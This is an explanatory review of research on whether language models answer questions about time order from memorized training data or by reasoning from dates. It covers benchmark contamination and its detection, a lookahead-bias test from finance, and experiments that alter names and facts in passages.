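# Whether language models answer questions about time from memory or by reasoning, and how to tell

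## Recall and inference in questions about time

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. A good deal of that writing concerns the past, and dates such as when wars began, governments fell and athletes changed clubs usually appear in it many times. So when a model correctly answers which of two things happened first, it may be repeating something it absorbed in training, or it may be working the answer out. Researchers have designed a range of experiments to distinguish the two.

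### Three ways to one answer

Take "Was Cristiano Ronaldo born before Lionel Messi?" The answer is yes: Ronaldo's birthday is 5 February 1985 and Messi's is 24 June 1987.

A model may have memorized the order of the two births. Football writers often compare Ronaldo's and Messi's ages. *Who came first in football*, from the football news site Goal, states that Ronaldo is older by two years and four months, and *Records Ronaldo and Messi have not broken (yet)*, from UEFA, European football's governing body, gives the difference as two years and 139 days. A model trained on enough sentences like these could answer yes without using a birth date.

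The model may instead have stored only the two birth years. It would then recall 1985 and 1987, compare them, and pick the answer that fits. It could do this even if no one had ever written a sentence that mentions both men. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair as its example, describes this process as a possible mechanism, and looks for it inside three small models.

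A user may also give the model the years in the prompt. Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) built the *ChronoSense* benchmark this way. In one item, the model is told that the fourth cholera pandemic ran from 1863 to 1875 and World War II from 1939 to 1945, and must judge whether the pandemic came before the war without any overlap. For the footballers, a user would supply 1985 and 1987, and the model would only have to compare them.

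In each case the model prints "yes", and a count of right answers cannot tell the cases apart. Putting the dates in the prompt does not settle the matter either, because a model that already holds those dates can ignore the ones in front of it. Islakoglu and Kalo checked for this by replacing the events' names with "Event A" and "Event B" and leaving the years alone. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 87% to 78%. Had it worked from the years alone, the names should have made no difference. (The effect was not universal: Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 56% to 61%.)

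A model can also answer correctly without using any of these methods. Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, and some habits do better. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that models ranking two things often ignore numbers they have memorized, and tests three cues they might use instead: which thing is more popular, which one the question mentions first, and which one tends to occur near words like "longest". The question above mentions Ronaldo first, so a model with a mild preference for whatever comes first would get it right for that reason alone.

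### Two questions inside "memory or reasoning"

Asking whether a model remembered or reasoned combines two separate questions: where the facts came from, and whether the model derived the order of events or already had it.

Recall means producing an answer, or a fact needed for it, from what training stored in the model. Inference means deriving an answer from facts, whether recalled or given in the prompt. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses "parametric memory" for the knowledge that training leaves in a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Context is the passage or list of facts given in the prompt with the question.

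In these terms, a model that recalls 1985 and 1987 and compares them uses parametric memory for the facts and inference for the order, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two it used. People tend to forget another combination, in which the context states the order outright ("Ronaldo, the older of the two") and the model only has to find the sentence.

*Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) varies the source of the facts. The model receives the question alone, with the Wikipedia page of the person concerned, or with a shuffled list of all the relevant facts and their dates. The last setup comes closest to testing inference because the list contains everything needed to answer, but a correct answer still does not prove that the model used the list.

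A few years ago, it was unclear whether a model could compare two recalled facts without writing them down first. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies (of 100,000 people in the main experiments), so they knew exactly what the training text contained. Models that could state a person's attributes almost perfectly did barely better than chance at comparing two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, even after 2.5 million training examples. They needed to write out the attributes first. GPT-4 had similar trouble with "Was Donald Trump born earlier than Nancy Pelosi?", and still did in May 2024.

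The strongest models can now often combine two recalled facts without writing out any steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models for the sum of two numbers they had to recall, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, and allowed no written steps. With prompts that repeated the problem or added filler, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Comparing two years is probably no harder than adding two numbers, so a current model that answers a question about time with only "yes" may well have compared the years rather than recalled the answer.

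### Training data, cutoff and contamination

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in 2025 cannot have stored the fact that Argentina lost the 2026 World Cup final. Birth dates from the 1980s fall before any model's cutoff.

Tan and colleagues asked models for the year a few years before or after a given year, a task that requires no knowledge of history. A version of T5, an older Google model, gave the exact year 47.5% of the time for dates between 2000 and 2020, but never more than 31.5% of the time for any other twenty-year span between 1900 and 2040. The researchers suspect that recent years occur more often in the training text. ChatGPT scored 99.6% on the same questions in 2023, so the weakness is gone, but the T5 result suggests that even calendar arithmetic can depend on how often a model has seen the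 dates involved.

A test is contaminated in the narrow sense if its questions appear in the training data, and in the wide sense if the facts that answer them do. The difference is large for questions about time. Allen-Zhu and Li use the narrow sense. They call a test uncontaminated if neither the question nor an equivalent appears in training, but the model has seen the same kind of question about other people. "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?" can pass that standard even though "Biden was born in 1942" appears all over the web. Meeting the standard rules out recall of a stored order of events, but the model can still recall the dates.

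In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues apply a similar filter to questions that chain two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They drop any question whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training text, because a model could have linked the two directly without using the year.

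Nearly every test about famous people is contaminated in the wide sense. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 92.7% of a sample of public figures and gave the right age for 97.1% of those it recognised. Altering the spelling of a name slightly did not help much, as the model still matched it to the real person 66% of the time.

### The kinds of time question

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, counts event ordering, durations, overlaps and causal chains as temporal reasoning. The benchmarks mostly ask questions of these kinds:

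- The date of an event: "When did World War II begin?" With no passage to read, only recall or a guess can answer it.
- What held at a given date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives the example of Ronaldo's club, which has no single answer until the question includes a year: Real Madrid in 2010, Juventus in 2020.
- Before or after, as with the two birthdays. "What team did Messi play for after Barcelona?" is a variant, from Tan and colleagues.
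- Overlap: "Was Ronaldo at Real Madrid while Messi was at Barcelona?" This takes four dates where a comparison of birthdays takes two.
- Duration and recurrence. ChronoSense has an unnamed event that first happened in 1909 and returns every 12 years, and the model must decide whether it happened again in 1921.
- Sorting a list of events into order.

Tan and colleagues sort questions about time into those that relate one time to another, an event to a time, or one event to another. Only the first kind ("What is the year after 2010?") can be answered without facts about the world. A model can work out the order of two events by dating both and comparing the dates, or by using a word like "before" or "during" in the text.

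"Before" and "after" are too imprecise to describe overlapping events, so ChronoSense uses the thirteen relations between time intervals that Allen (1983) listed in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*. They are before, meets, overlaps, starts, during and finishes, the inverse of each (after, contains and so on), and equals. Each depends only on the order of the intervals' start and end points, and exactly one holds for any pair. For example, Ronaldo's years at Real Madrid (2009 to 2018) fall "during" Messi's at Barcelona (2004 to 2021). Models' accuracy varies by relation. With the years in the prompt and no worked examples, GPT-4o answered 91% of "before" questions correctly and 69% of "equals" questions.

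Allen also observed that much of what people know about time is relative and comes without dates. Someone can be sure that a letter came after a decision without knowing what day it came. Storing the order of events rather than their dates is therefore not a defect in itself, because the order is often all that anyone wrote down.

### Why the source of an answer matters

Recall is fine for a user who wants to know which footballer is older, and is probably more reliable than arithmetic. But if a model got a high score on famous events by recall, the score doesn't show how well it will do on other material. A hospital's notes on one patient are in no public training set, and the same goes for a company's emails in a lawsuit, last week's news, and an invented scenario in a planning exercise. Here the model has to take the facts from the prompt and derive the order. Allen already gave medical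 records as a case where the time course of events is critical, and Islakoglu and Kalo raise the concern about recalled scores for historical analysis, legal work and medical timelines.

Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) found in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* that knowledge contributed more to scores on temporal benchmarks than quantitative or logical reasoning did. They write that the benchmarks "largely reward models for remembering how time typically works". This kind of memory differs from recalling a specific fact, such as a birthday. Knowing roughly how long a war or a hospital stay lasts would help somewhat with private records, but it would mislead on the records where something unusual happened.

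### What each kind of evidence can exclude

In the table, "stored order" means the model learned the order itself, "recalled dates" means it retrieves dates from parametric memory and compares them, and "dates in the prompt" means it reads the dates there and compares them.

| Evidence | Can exclude | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer to a question with no passage | Dates in the prompt | Stored order, recalled dates |
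| A search of the training text that finds no comparison of the two events | Stored order, as far as the search reaches | Recalled dates, dates in the prompt |
| A right answer about events after the cutoff, with their dates supplied | Stored order, recalled dates | Dates in the prompt |
| A real passage with dates changed so that the order reverses | Stored order and recalled dates, if the answer follows the passage; dates in the prompt, if it follows history | Whichever fits the answer |
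| Matched real and invented passages | Stored order and recalled dates, on the invented passage only | All three on the real passage |
| Wholly invented events | Stored order, recalled dates | Dates in the prompt |
| Order questions, without a passage, on events whose dates the model states correctly | Dates in the prompt | Stored order, recalled dates |
| A change to the trace of a date inside the network that changes the answer | Stored order as the only source | Recalled dates, or dates in the prompt if it had any |

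Each entry applies to the answers tested, not to the model in general. A model that orders invented events perfectly can work from the prompt, but it may still answer from a memorized order when asked about Ronaldo and Messi.

Results from the matched passages need careful interpretation, because familiar names can help a model without supplying the answer. Tighidet and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on real passages and 92.30% on copies with invented names, dates and numbers. Only about 2% of its mistakes on the invented copies repeated the answer that was true of the original. Something about the real passages made them easier, but in most cases the model was not simply giving a remembered answer.

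No row of the table rules out guessing, but a guess is less likely to be right when a question has more possible answers. Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, but puts five events in the correct order only about once in 120 tries.

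## Checking what a model could have learned in training

The most direct way to find out whether a model could have remembered an answer is to search its training text. Searching for the question alone is not enough, because for most tests about famous events, the training text contains the facts needed for the answers but not the questions themselves. For example, "Did the Berlin Wall fall before Nelson Mandela left prison?" may not appear in any training set, but many web pages give the two dates, November 1989 and February 1990.

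### Leaked questions and known answers

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies the ways an answer can reach a model by which remedy fails to prevent each one. Contamination is "direct" when the test item itself gets into the training data in any form, including a paraphrase or translation. It is "derivative" when the item stays private but the training data includes the documents its writers worked from. It is "temporal" when the outcome the item asks about was already known at the model's cutoff. A case is direct rather than derivative if keeping the test secret would have prevented the exposure.

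Keeping the Berlin Wall question secret would not help, since the model would still have both dates from training. Checking for shared wording would not help either because, as Angulo and colleagues point out, a newly written question has no wording in common with the training text. Most detection tools look for leaked questions, so they miss cases where the training text contained only the facts needed to answer.

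### How well the detectors work

If the training data is public, an auditor can search it. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and checked 24 benchmarks against it. They cut each test item into overlapping 50-character strings and searched for each one. They labelled an item "dirty" if the corpus contained at least 80% of its strings and "clean" if it contained fewer than 20%. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, was among the worst cases, with contamination of up to 40%. For reading tests they searched for the passage instead of the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so some of that 40% probably arises only because Wikipedia is on the web. For questions about time, though, the passage is what matters, because it holds the facts.

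The developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data, so auditors have to infer what a model trained on from how it behaves. One recent method, CoDeC, compares the probability a model assigns to a test item on its own with the probability it assigns when the item follows another example from the same test. If the material is new to the model, the example usually raises the probability, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the material, the example adds little and can even lower the probability. CoDeC's score is the share of items for which the probability fell, and the method treats a score above 0.8 as strong contamination. Another method, dataset inference, compares the suspect items with similar items that the model has certainly not seen, and tests whether the model is systematically more familiar with the suspect ones.

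Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew whether the model had trained on the text. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. On the Pythia models, whose training data is public, CoDeC flagged every set of text as training data, including the sets held out of training. Dataset inference did well on Pythia but wrongly flagged parts of two tests as training data for the OLMo 2 models. The reference items for those parts came from another part of the same test and may have differed in difficulty or style.

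Methods that need only a model's text output have done worse. One hides a name in a passage and asks the model to fill it in, on the theory that only a model that has seen the passage will get it right. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested this and similar methods on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the methods scored about 0.5, which is chance level. The more advanced models did better on both seen and unseen passages, probably because they could work out the missing piece from the surrounding text. A right answer may therefore come from either memory or inference.

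A finding of "no contamination" may also mean only that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share that an audit can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of test items and e measures how well the detector separates seen from unseen items, in standard deviations. With 1,000 items and a detector that separates them by half a standard deviation, the smallest detectable share is about 16%. To detect a 5% leak, the same detector would need nearly 10,000 items, far more than most tests contain. (The formula is only a rough guide. Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable when it called for small samples.)

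Better detectors of this kind would help little with the Berlin Wall question, since they look for traces of a test that nobody leaked.

### Measuring exposure to the fact

Researchers with access to the training data can count how often a fact appears in it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* for OLMo 7B, an open model, and 1,197 facts such as the capital of France. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer ("France" and "Paris"). Across twelve languages, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. In English, predicting that the model knows a fact if at least 108 documents contain the pair was correct for 82% of the facts.

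The number of times a fact appears in the training data predicts recall well on average, but less reliably for a single fact. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency alone does not determine which facts they learn and forget. The point in training at which a fact appears may matter too.

To check whether a model could have memorized that the Berlin Wall fell before Mandela's release, a researcher would need to count the training documents that pair the Wall's fall with 1989, those that pair Mandela's release with 1990, and those that mention both events. Many documents mentioning both would make it plausible that the model stored the order itself. High counts for the dates alone would suggest that the model has to compare them. The counts would be noisy, because a page can mention Mandela and 1990 for other reasons. They are also possible only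 for models with open training data.

### Two early checks on time questions

For closed models, the public web can stand in for the training data. In *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) gave three reviewers questions from existing benchmarks about time, such as which team an American football player was on from 2012 to 2013. The reviewers could open at most five web pages per question and had to find the answer without any reasoning. They found it for 88% to 98.8% of the questions. Models are trained on much of the same web, so the answers were very likely in their training data too.

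Uddin and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4, one with a training cutoff of September 2021 and the other of December 2023. They asked both versions 150 questions from each of three benchmarks designed to stay ahead of training data. Answers were judged as of 2023, and the models had no passage to read. The newer version's scores were 2 to 2.8 times the older version's. The older version had struggled largely because the answers lay beyond its cutoff. Uddin and colleagues assumed that the cutoff was the main difference between the versions, but they could not confirm this because OpenAI is secretive about its models.

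Both results are out of date. Current models have later cutoffs and recall more of their training data, so they can almost certainly answer a larger share of such questions from memory. Researchers still use the two-cutoff comparison. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) applies it to currency forecasts, checking whether GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 diverge after GPT-3.5's cutoff. A gap that opens then suggests that GPT-4o is using memory, but GPT-4o is also the better model, and comparing two commercial models can't fully separate the two effects.

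### Why questions written after a cutoff expire

Asking only about events after a model's cutoff works for one model at a time. People stopped adding new questions to RealTimeQA, one of the three benchmarks in the two-cutoff check, in January 2024. Any model with a later cutoff may have trained on pages that answer every question in it, which makes it a test of general knowledge rather than of unseen events. The same happens to a test that has passed an audit, since, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, detectors cannot certify that a test will stay clean after the next web crawl.

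Even with a fresh question set, a model that can search the web during the test can look up events after its training cutoff. Organisers also fix some dates far in advance. FIFA announced the date of the 2026 World Cup final in early 2024, so a model with a 2025 cutoff could know when the match would take place without knowing who won. This affects questions about the order of events more than questions about results.

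Researchers can instead train models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of such models with yearly cutoffs. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rises steadily on text from after 2020, and the models with other cutoffs show the same pattern. This confirms that their training data did not include later text. Because the models differ mainly in their cutoffs, comparing them also shows how much memory helps. Trading on the latest model's reading of past news headlines earned 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), against 28.3 for models trained only up to the year before each headline. This method requires training a series of models from scratch, and the results may not carry over to the far larger models that people use.

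### Asking for the answer with no evidence

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025, revised June 2026) measures recall in the model itself. The paper is about finance, where researchers ask models to predict from a past headline whether a share price would rise. If the training data covers what happened next, the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it, a problem economists call lookahead bias.

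The method starts with a second prompt that leaves out the headline. It gives only the company's name, its stock-market ticker and a date, and asks whether the closing price went up or down compared with the previous trading day. It tells the model to rely only on what it recalls about that date and to reply with one word: up, down or unknown. Before the model prints anything, it has assigned a probability to each possible next word, and Gao and colleagues read off the probabilities of these three. They call the total for the two directions the Lookahead Propensity, or LAP:

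LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model commits to a direction, and a LAP near 0 means it abstains. The prompt contains no news, so anything that leads the model to commit must come from training.

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients. Its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A researcher who showed this model the Kodak headline and got the forecast "good news" would learn little about its judgment, because the answer could have come from memory.

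Llama-3.3-70B has a training cutoff of December 2023. Over 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, LAP averaged 0.41, with a peak of about 0.88 in 2020. In 7,806 queries for 2024, it stayed below 0.0001. This sharp drop at the cutoff is good evidence that LAP tracks exposure in training.

But a model can commit to a direction and be wrong, so Gao and colleagues also checked whether its recollections were accurate. They subtracted P(down) from P(up) and found that the difference weakly predicted the next day's return. When the difference was one standard deviation higher, the return was on average 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3% of a standard deviation of returns. Kodak is therefore an extreme case, and many of the model's confident recollections must have been guesses.

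### Testing whether recall feeds the forecast

A model may have memorized an outcome and still base its forecast on the headline. Gao and colleagues write the forecast as the sum of what the headline justifies and a leak from memory. The leak is the unforeseeable part of the outcome, multiplied by how much of it the model has memorized (measured by LAP) and by γ, the degree to which the model's forecasts use what it has memorized. Forecasts should be better on days the model has memorized than on other days if γ is above zero, but not if γ is zero.

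To test this, they fit a regression:

next-day return = φ × forecast + η × LAP + δ × (forecast × LAP) + controls

The forecast is +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. δ is the coefficient on the product of the forecast and LAP, and a positive δ is the sign of leakage. The estimated δ was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A forecast one step better went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1. In a similar exercise, the model forecast companies' capital spending from transcripts of their earnings calls, and δ was again positive but only just significant.

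For 2024, when the model could not have remembered the outcomes, δ was not significant. The forecasts still worked that year, and the effect of a one-step better forecast was larger (0.436 points) than in 2012–2023 (0.209). So the model could draw useful conclusions from headlines without remembering the outcome.

Something other than leakage could explain the positive δ. The proof that a positive δ means leakage assumes that unforeseeable price moves are equally large whether LAP is high or low. That is doubtful, because LAP peaked in 2020, a year of large price swings. If headlines moved prices more on the heavily reported days that models remember best, δ would be positive without any leakage. The check on 2024 can't show which explanation is right, because LAP was close to zero for every headline that year, which gave the regression almost no variation to use.

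In the earnings-call results, the model's tiny leanings towards "up" or "down" still predicted capital spending after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98. The model could not have remembered those quarters, so it probably had a general sense of which companies tend to spend more. A prompt without evidence still lets the model use this kind of background knowledge.

### The same query for the order of events

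The method carries over to questions about time with few changes. An evaluator asks which of two events came first, without giving a passage or dates, and allows the answer "unknown". The sum of the probabilities of the two event names then takes the place of LAP. A value near 1 for the Wall and Mandela would mean that the model almost always names one of them as first, even with no passage or dates. If a provider does not reveal probabilities, the evaluator can ask the question many times and count the answers.

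Background knowledge is a larger problem here than in finance. A model that has never seen the date of either invention can guess that the telegraph came before the telephone. An evaluator also can't tell from a high score whether the model memorized the order or recalled both dates, because a strong model can compare the dates before it prints its first word. So the evaluator should ask for each date separately as well.

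Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could date events without asking them a question. They put a date in front of a news headline, as in "It is 16 September, 2023", and measured the probability the model assigned to the whole text. They repeated this for different years and took the most probable year as the model's answer, then did the same for the month and the day. The base version of Google's Gemma-2 27B did best of the models they tested, getting the year right for 55% of events and the exact day for about 2%. The version tuned to follow instructions got the year right for only 44%. A model's training may therefore contain a date that its chat version fails to produce, so a low score on the recall query is weaker evidence than a high one.

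If a model gives a probability for every year, an evaluator can calculate the order that its recalled dates imply. Suppose the model gives event A a 60% chance of 1990 and a 40% chance of 1992, and gives event B an even chance of 1991 or 1993. A certainly came first if it happened in 1990, and had a 50% chance of coming first if it happened in 1992, so the recalled dates imply an 80% chance that A came first (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). If the model gives A a probability near 100% when asked directly which event came first, it has probably stored something beyond the two dates.

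A test like Gao and colleagues' regression would compare this recall score with the model's accuracy when it has a passage. If the passage contains every date the model needs, accuracy should not depend on the recall score. If accuracy rises with the score, that would suggest that memory is helping, but it could also mean that writers describe famous events more clearly, the same confound as with the volatile days of 2020. Changing the passage to contradict history would separate the two explanations, because relying on memory would then lower accuracy.

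### From available to used

Counting documents, searching the web and comparing cutoffs all show that a model could have learned an answer, but not how often it did. Reviewers found nearly all the answers to Uddin and colleagues' questions online, yet GPT-4 correctly answered only 33% to 44% of questions from the same benchmarks when it wasn't given a passage.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) directly measured the gap between a model's exposure to information and the effect of that exposure. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a secret fact that determined which was correct, so a model without the fact could only guess. For each of two models, he trained pairs of adapters, small add-ons that modify a model's behaviour. He trained one adapter in each pair on the secrets for half of the tasks and the other on the secrets for the rest. Every task therefore had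 one version of the model that had been trained on its secret and another, trained in the same way, that had not.

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of 25%. Each secret had appeared 64 times in training, yet the exposed models still got most of the tasks wrong. The size of the effect partly reflects the design, because Singh ran the adapters at less than half strength. He could measure it only because he controlled which answers each model had seen. Researchers outside the developers can't do that for real events such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, so they have to compare questions that a model remembers well with questions that it remembers badly, and rule out other differences between them.

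## Changing the names and answers in real passages

An evaluator can keep the question and edit the passage that comes with it, instead of comparing questions about well-memorized facts with questions about poorly memorized ones. A model that relies on memory should start to make mistakes when the edits remove names or contradict facts it has memorized.

### The Chelsea coaches

In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini Advanced a dated list of Chelsea football club's head coaches and asked who coached the club before Pochettino. They then repeated the question with "a club" in place of Chelsea and labels in place of the names.

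| Name | Label | Dates in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pochettino | E5 | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| Potter | E4 | September 2022 to April 2023 |
| Tuchel | E3 | January 2021 to September 2022 |
| Lampard | E2 | July 2019 to January 2021, and April to June 2023 |
| Sarri | E1 | July 2018 to June 2019 |

The right answer is Lampard, who came back for a few months after Potter left. Gemini gave that answer and mentioned his second spell when it was given the real names, but it answered E4, the label for Potter, when it was given labels instead.

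Fatemi and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have relied on what it knew about Chelsea. That is plausible, since a model that remembers Lampard's return does not need to notice that one row of the list contains two periods. But the pair proves only that Gemini had every date it needed and still got the answer wrong once. The labels may have caused the mistake, because they run in date order and so make E4 look like the coach before E5 unless you check the dates, a hint the surnames didn't give. Chance may also have played a part, because chatbots choose words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on another try.

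An evaluator could test these explanations by asking each version many times, shuffling the rows and using labels with no natural order. Even then, the choice of label can matter. In *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models rated how similar times and events were. When the researchers replaced numbered labels with the names of rare animals, the ratings of one model, Qwen3-30B, followed a similar pattern for events within 50 years but a different one for more distant events.

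### Event A and Event B

Islakoglu and Kalo made the same kind of change on a much larger scale when they replaced the names in ChronoSense's true/false questions with "Event A" and "Event B". GPT-4o's score fell nine points and GPT-4o-mini's fell eight (from 72% to 64%), while Phi-3-mini's rose five.

The other four models' scores are of little use, because many of their answers were neither "True" nor "False", and Islakoglu and Kalo counted those as wrong. With real names, Gemma2-9B scored 9% and Llama3.1-8B scored 13%, where guessing would give 50%. Mistral-7B's drop from 50% to 23% in the abstract version is weak evidence that it relied on memory, because it gave unclear answers to at least half of the abstract questions in most categories. Mixtral-8x7B had the same problem in five of the thirteen categories.

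Phi-3-mini's improvement is also misleading. In eight of the thirteen categories, its abstract score was within a point of 50%, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer. The gain came mostly from three categories ("contains", "overlaps" and "equals").

GPT-4o's scores are more informative when broken down by the relation that the question asks about. Ten of the thirteen relations form pairs in which Event A starts first in one and Event B in the other:

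| Event A starts first | Real names | Abstract | Event B starts first | Real names | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 91.4% | 91.8% | After | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| Meets | 91.0% | 93.8% | Met by | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| Contains | 88.4% | 84.8% | During | 87.8% | 80.6% |
| Finished by | 92.6% | 85.2% | Finishes | 90.8% | 70.8% |
| Overlaps | 88.4% | 77.0% | Overlapped by | 84.2% | 55.2% |

If GPT-4o had been answering from a memorized order of events, "before" and "after" should have suffered most, since writers often state which of two events came first and rarely state that one "finishes" another. Those two hardly changed. In every pair, the abstract version did more damage to the relation in which Event B starts first, with an average loss of 13.6 points against 3.8. The alphabet probably contributed to this, because A comes before B and a model that leans on that will struggle when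 B happened first. (Half of the questions describe a relation that doesn't hold, so the actual order of the events varied within each category.)

So the nine-point drop is weak evidence that GPT-4o remembered the events. Islakoglu and Kalo say only that models "may rely on memorization". They also gave no worked examples with the abstract version. With real names, one worked example raised GPT-4o's score from 87% to 93%, and it might have helped at least as much with the abstract questions.

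Newer models have little trouble with unnamed events. In *QSTRBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered at least 192 of 195 questions about Allen's relations between intervals called X and Y. That task has no dates and differs from ChronoSense, but the result makes it unlikely that a current model would lose nine points just because an event is called "Event A".

### Four versions of the same question

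Hiding the names takes away a cue. Changing the answer goes further, because memory then gives an answer that counts as wrong. Uddin and colleagues did both, with a GPT-4 model and questions from three benchmarks about who held which job or played for which team at what time. They asked each question in four ways:

- with no passage: "Where did Leo Messi play in 2010?"
- with the original Wikipedia passage, in which Messi played for FC Barcelona
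- with an altered answer, so that the passage had Messi playing for "FC Aftermath", which became the correct answer
- with an altered answer and name, so that both the question and the passage were about "Teo Tsiuri" of FC Aftermath

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on 150 questions of each type. The last two columns are predictions derived in the next part of this section.

| Questions | No passage | Original | Altered answer | Altered answer and name | Predicted if reading wins | Predicted if recall wins |
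|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, Easy | 44% | 74% | 52% | 46% | 54% | 30% |
| TimeQA, Hard | 39% | 71% | 56% | 37% | 52% | 32% |
| TempReason, Event-Time | 40% | 66% | 28% | 32% | 43% | 26% |
| TempReason, Event-Event | 35% | 69% | 40% | 37% | 52% | 34% |
| MenatQA, Scope | 39% | 80% | 53% | 41% | 67% | 41% |
| MenatQA, Order | 35% | 75% | 57% | 43% | 62% | 40% |

A seventh set, MenatQA's "what if" questions, had no altered versions because the answers do not appear in the passages. On those questions GPT-4 scored 33% without a passage and 54% with one.

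Uddin and colleagues point out that GPT-4 did about as well on passages with a changed name and answer as it did with no passage. They conclude that it was answering from memorized facts rather than reasoning about the passage.

The two scores are close, but they measure different abilities. Without a passage, a model can get the Messi question right only by recalling Barcelona or guessing. In the Teo Tsiuri version, the correct answer is FC Aftermath, which a model cannot recall because Uddin and colleagues made it up. A model that worked only from memory would score close to zero on that version. GPT-4 scored between 32% and 46%, so it must have taken nearly all of its correct answers from the passage.

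### Two routes to an answer

A simple calculation gives a better idea of what GPT-4 was doing. Suppose it can reach the right answer by recalling it or by reading the passage, and that it answers correctly if either route works. Call the chance that recall works m and the chance that reading works r. If the two are independent, the original passage should give:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)

The score with no passage is an estimate of m. For TimeQA Easy, m is 44% and accuracy with the original passage is 74%, so:

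r = (74 − 44) / (100 − 44) ≈ 54%

Reading alone should therefore succeed on about 54% of the questions. In the altered-answer version, only reading can produce the right answer, so GPT-4 should score 54% if it answers from the passage whenever its memory disagrees. It scored 52%. The results on these questions are what one would expect if GPT-4 read the altered passages as well as the original ones and lost only the help of its memory.

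Now suppose that GPT-4 trusts its memory whenever it disagrees with the passage. It would then get an altered question right only if reading works and recall fails, with probability r × (1 − m). For TimeQA Easy that is 30%, the original score minus the no-passage score. The observed score is much higher, at 52%.

TempReason's Event-Time questions give the opposite result. GPT-4 scored 28%, close to the 26% predicted if it follows its memory over the passage and well below the 43% predicted if it follows the passage. However, the edited passages may just have been harder to read. GPT-4 has no memories of Teo Tsiuri, so if memory were the cause, changing the name as well should have brought the score back to about 43%. It only reached 32%.

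The same thing happened with the other question types. When both the answer and the name were changed, scores were 8 to 26 points below the reading prediction in all six rows. Conflict with memory cannot explain this unless GPT-4 recognised the real person behind the new name. The other likely cause is that the edits damaged the passages.

The predictions rest on several assumptions:

- Recall and reading succeed independently. This is doubtful, because famous people probably have clearer Wikipedia pages as well as a larger place in a model's memory. If success on the two routes tends to coincide, reading alone works more often than the formula suggests. Without the assumption, the TimeQA Easy scores are compatible with any value of r from 30% (the two routes never succeed on the same question) to 74% (reading works on every question that recall does).
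- A passage doesn't change how often recall works. In practice, a model with a passage may make less use of its memory.
- GPT-4 picks the right answer whenever one route finds it. In reality a wrong memory may sometimes beat a correct reading.
- Editing a passage does not make it harder to read. The scores for altered names suggest that this is false.

The samples are also small. With 150 questions, the prediction of 54% has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so its close match with the observed 52% is partly luck. The 15-point shortfall on Event-Time is a little under two standard errors. The six rows are not separate confirmations either, because *MenatQA* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2023) built its questions from TimeQA. In addition, 14% of *MenatQA*'s questions have no answer in the passage to replace.

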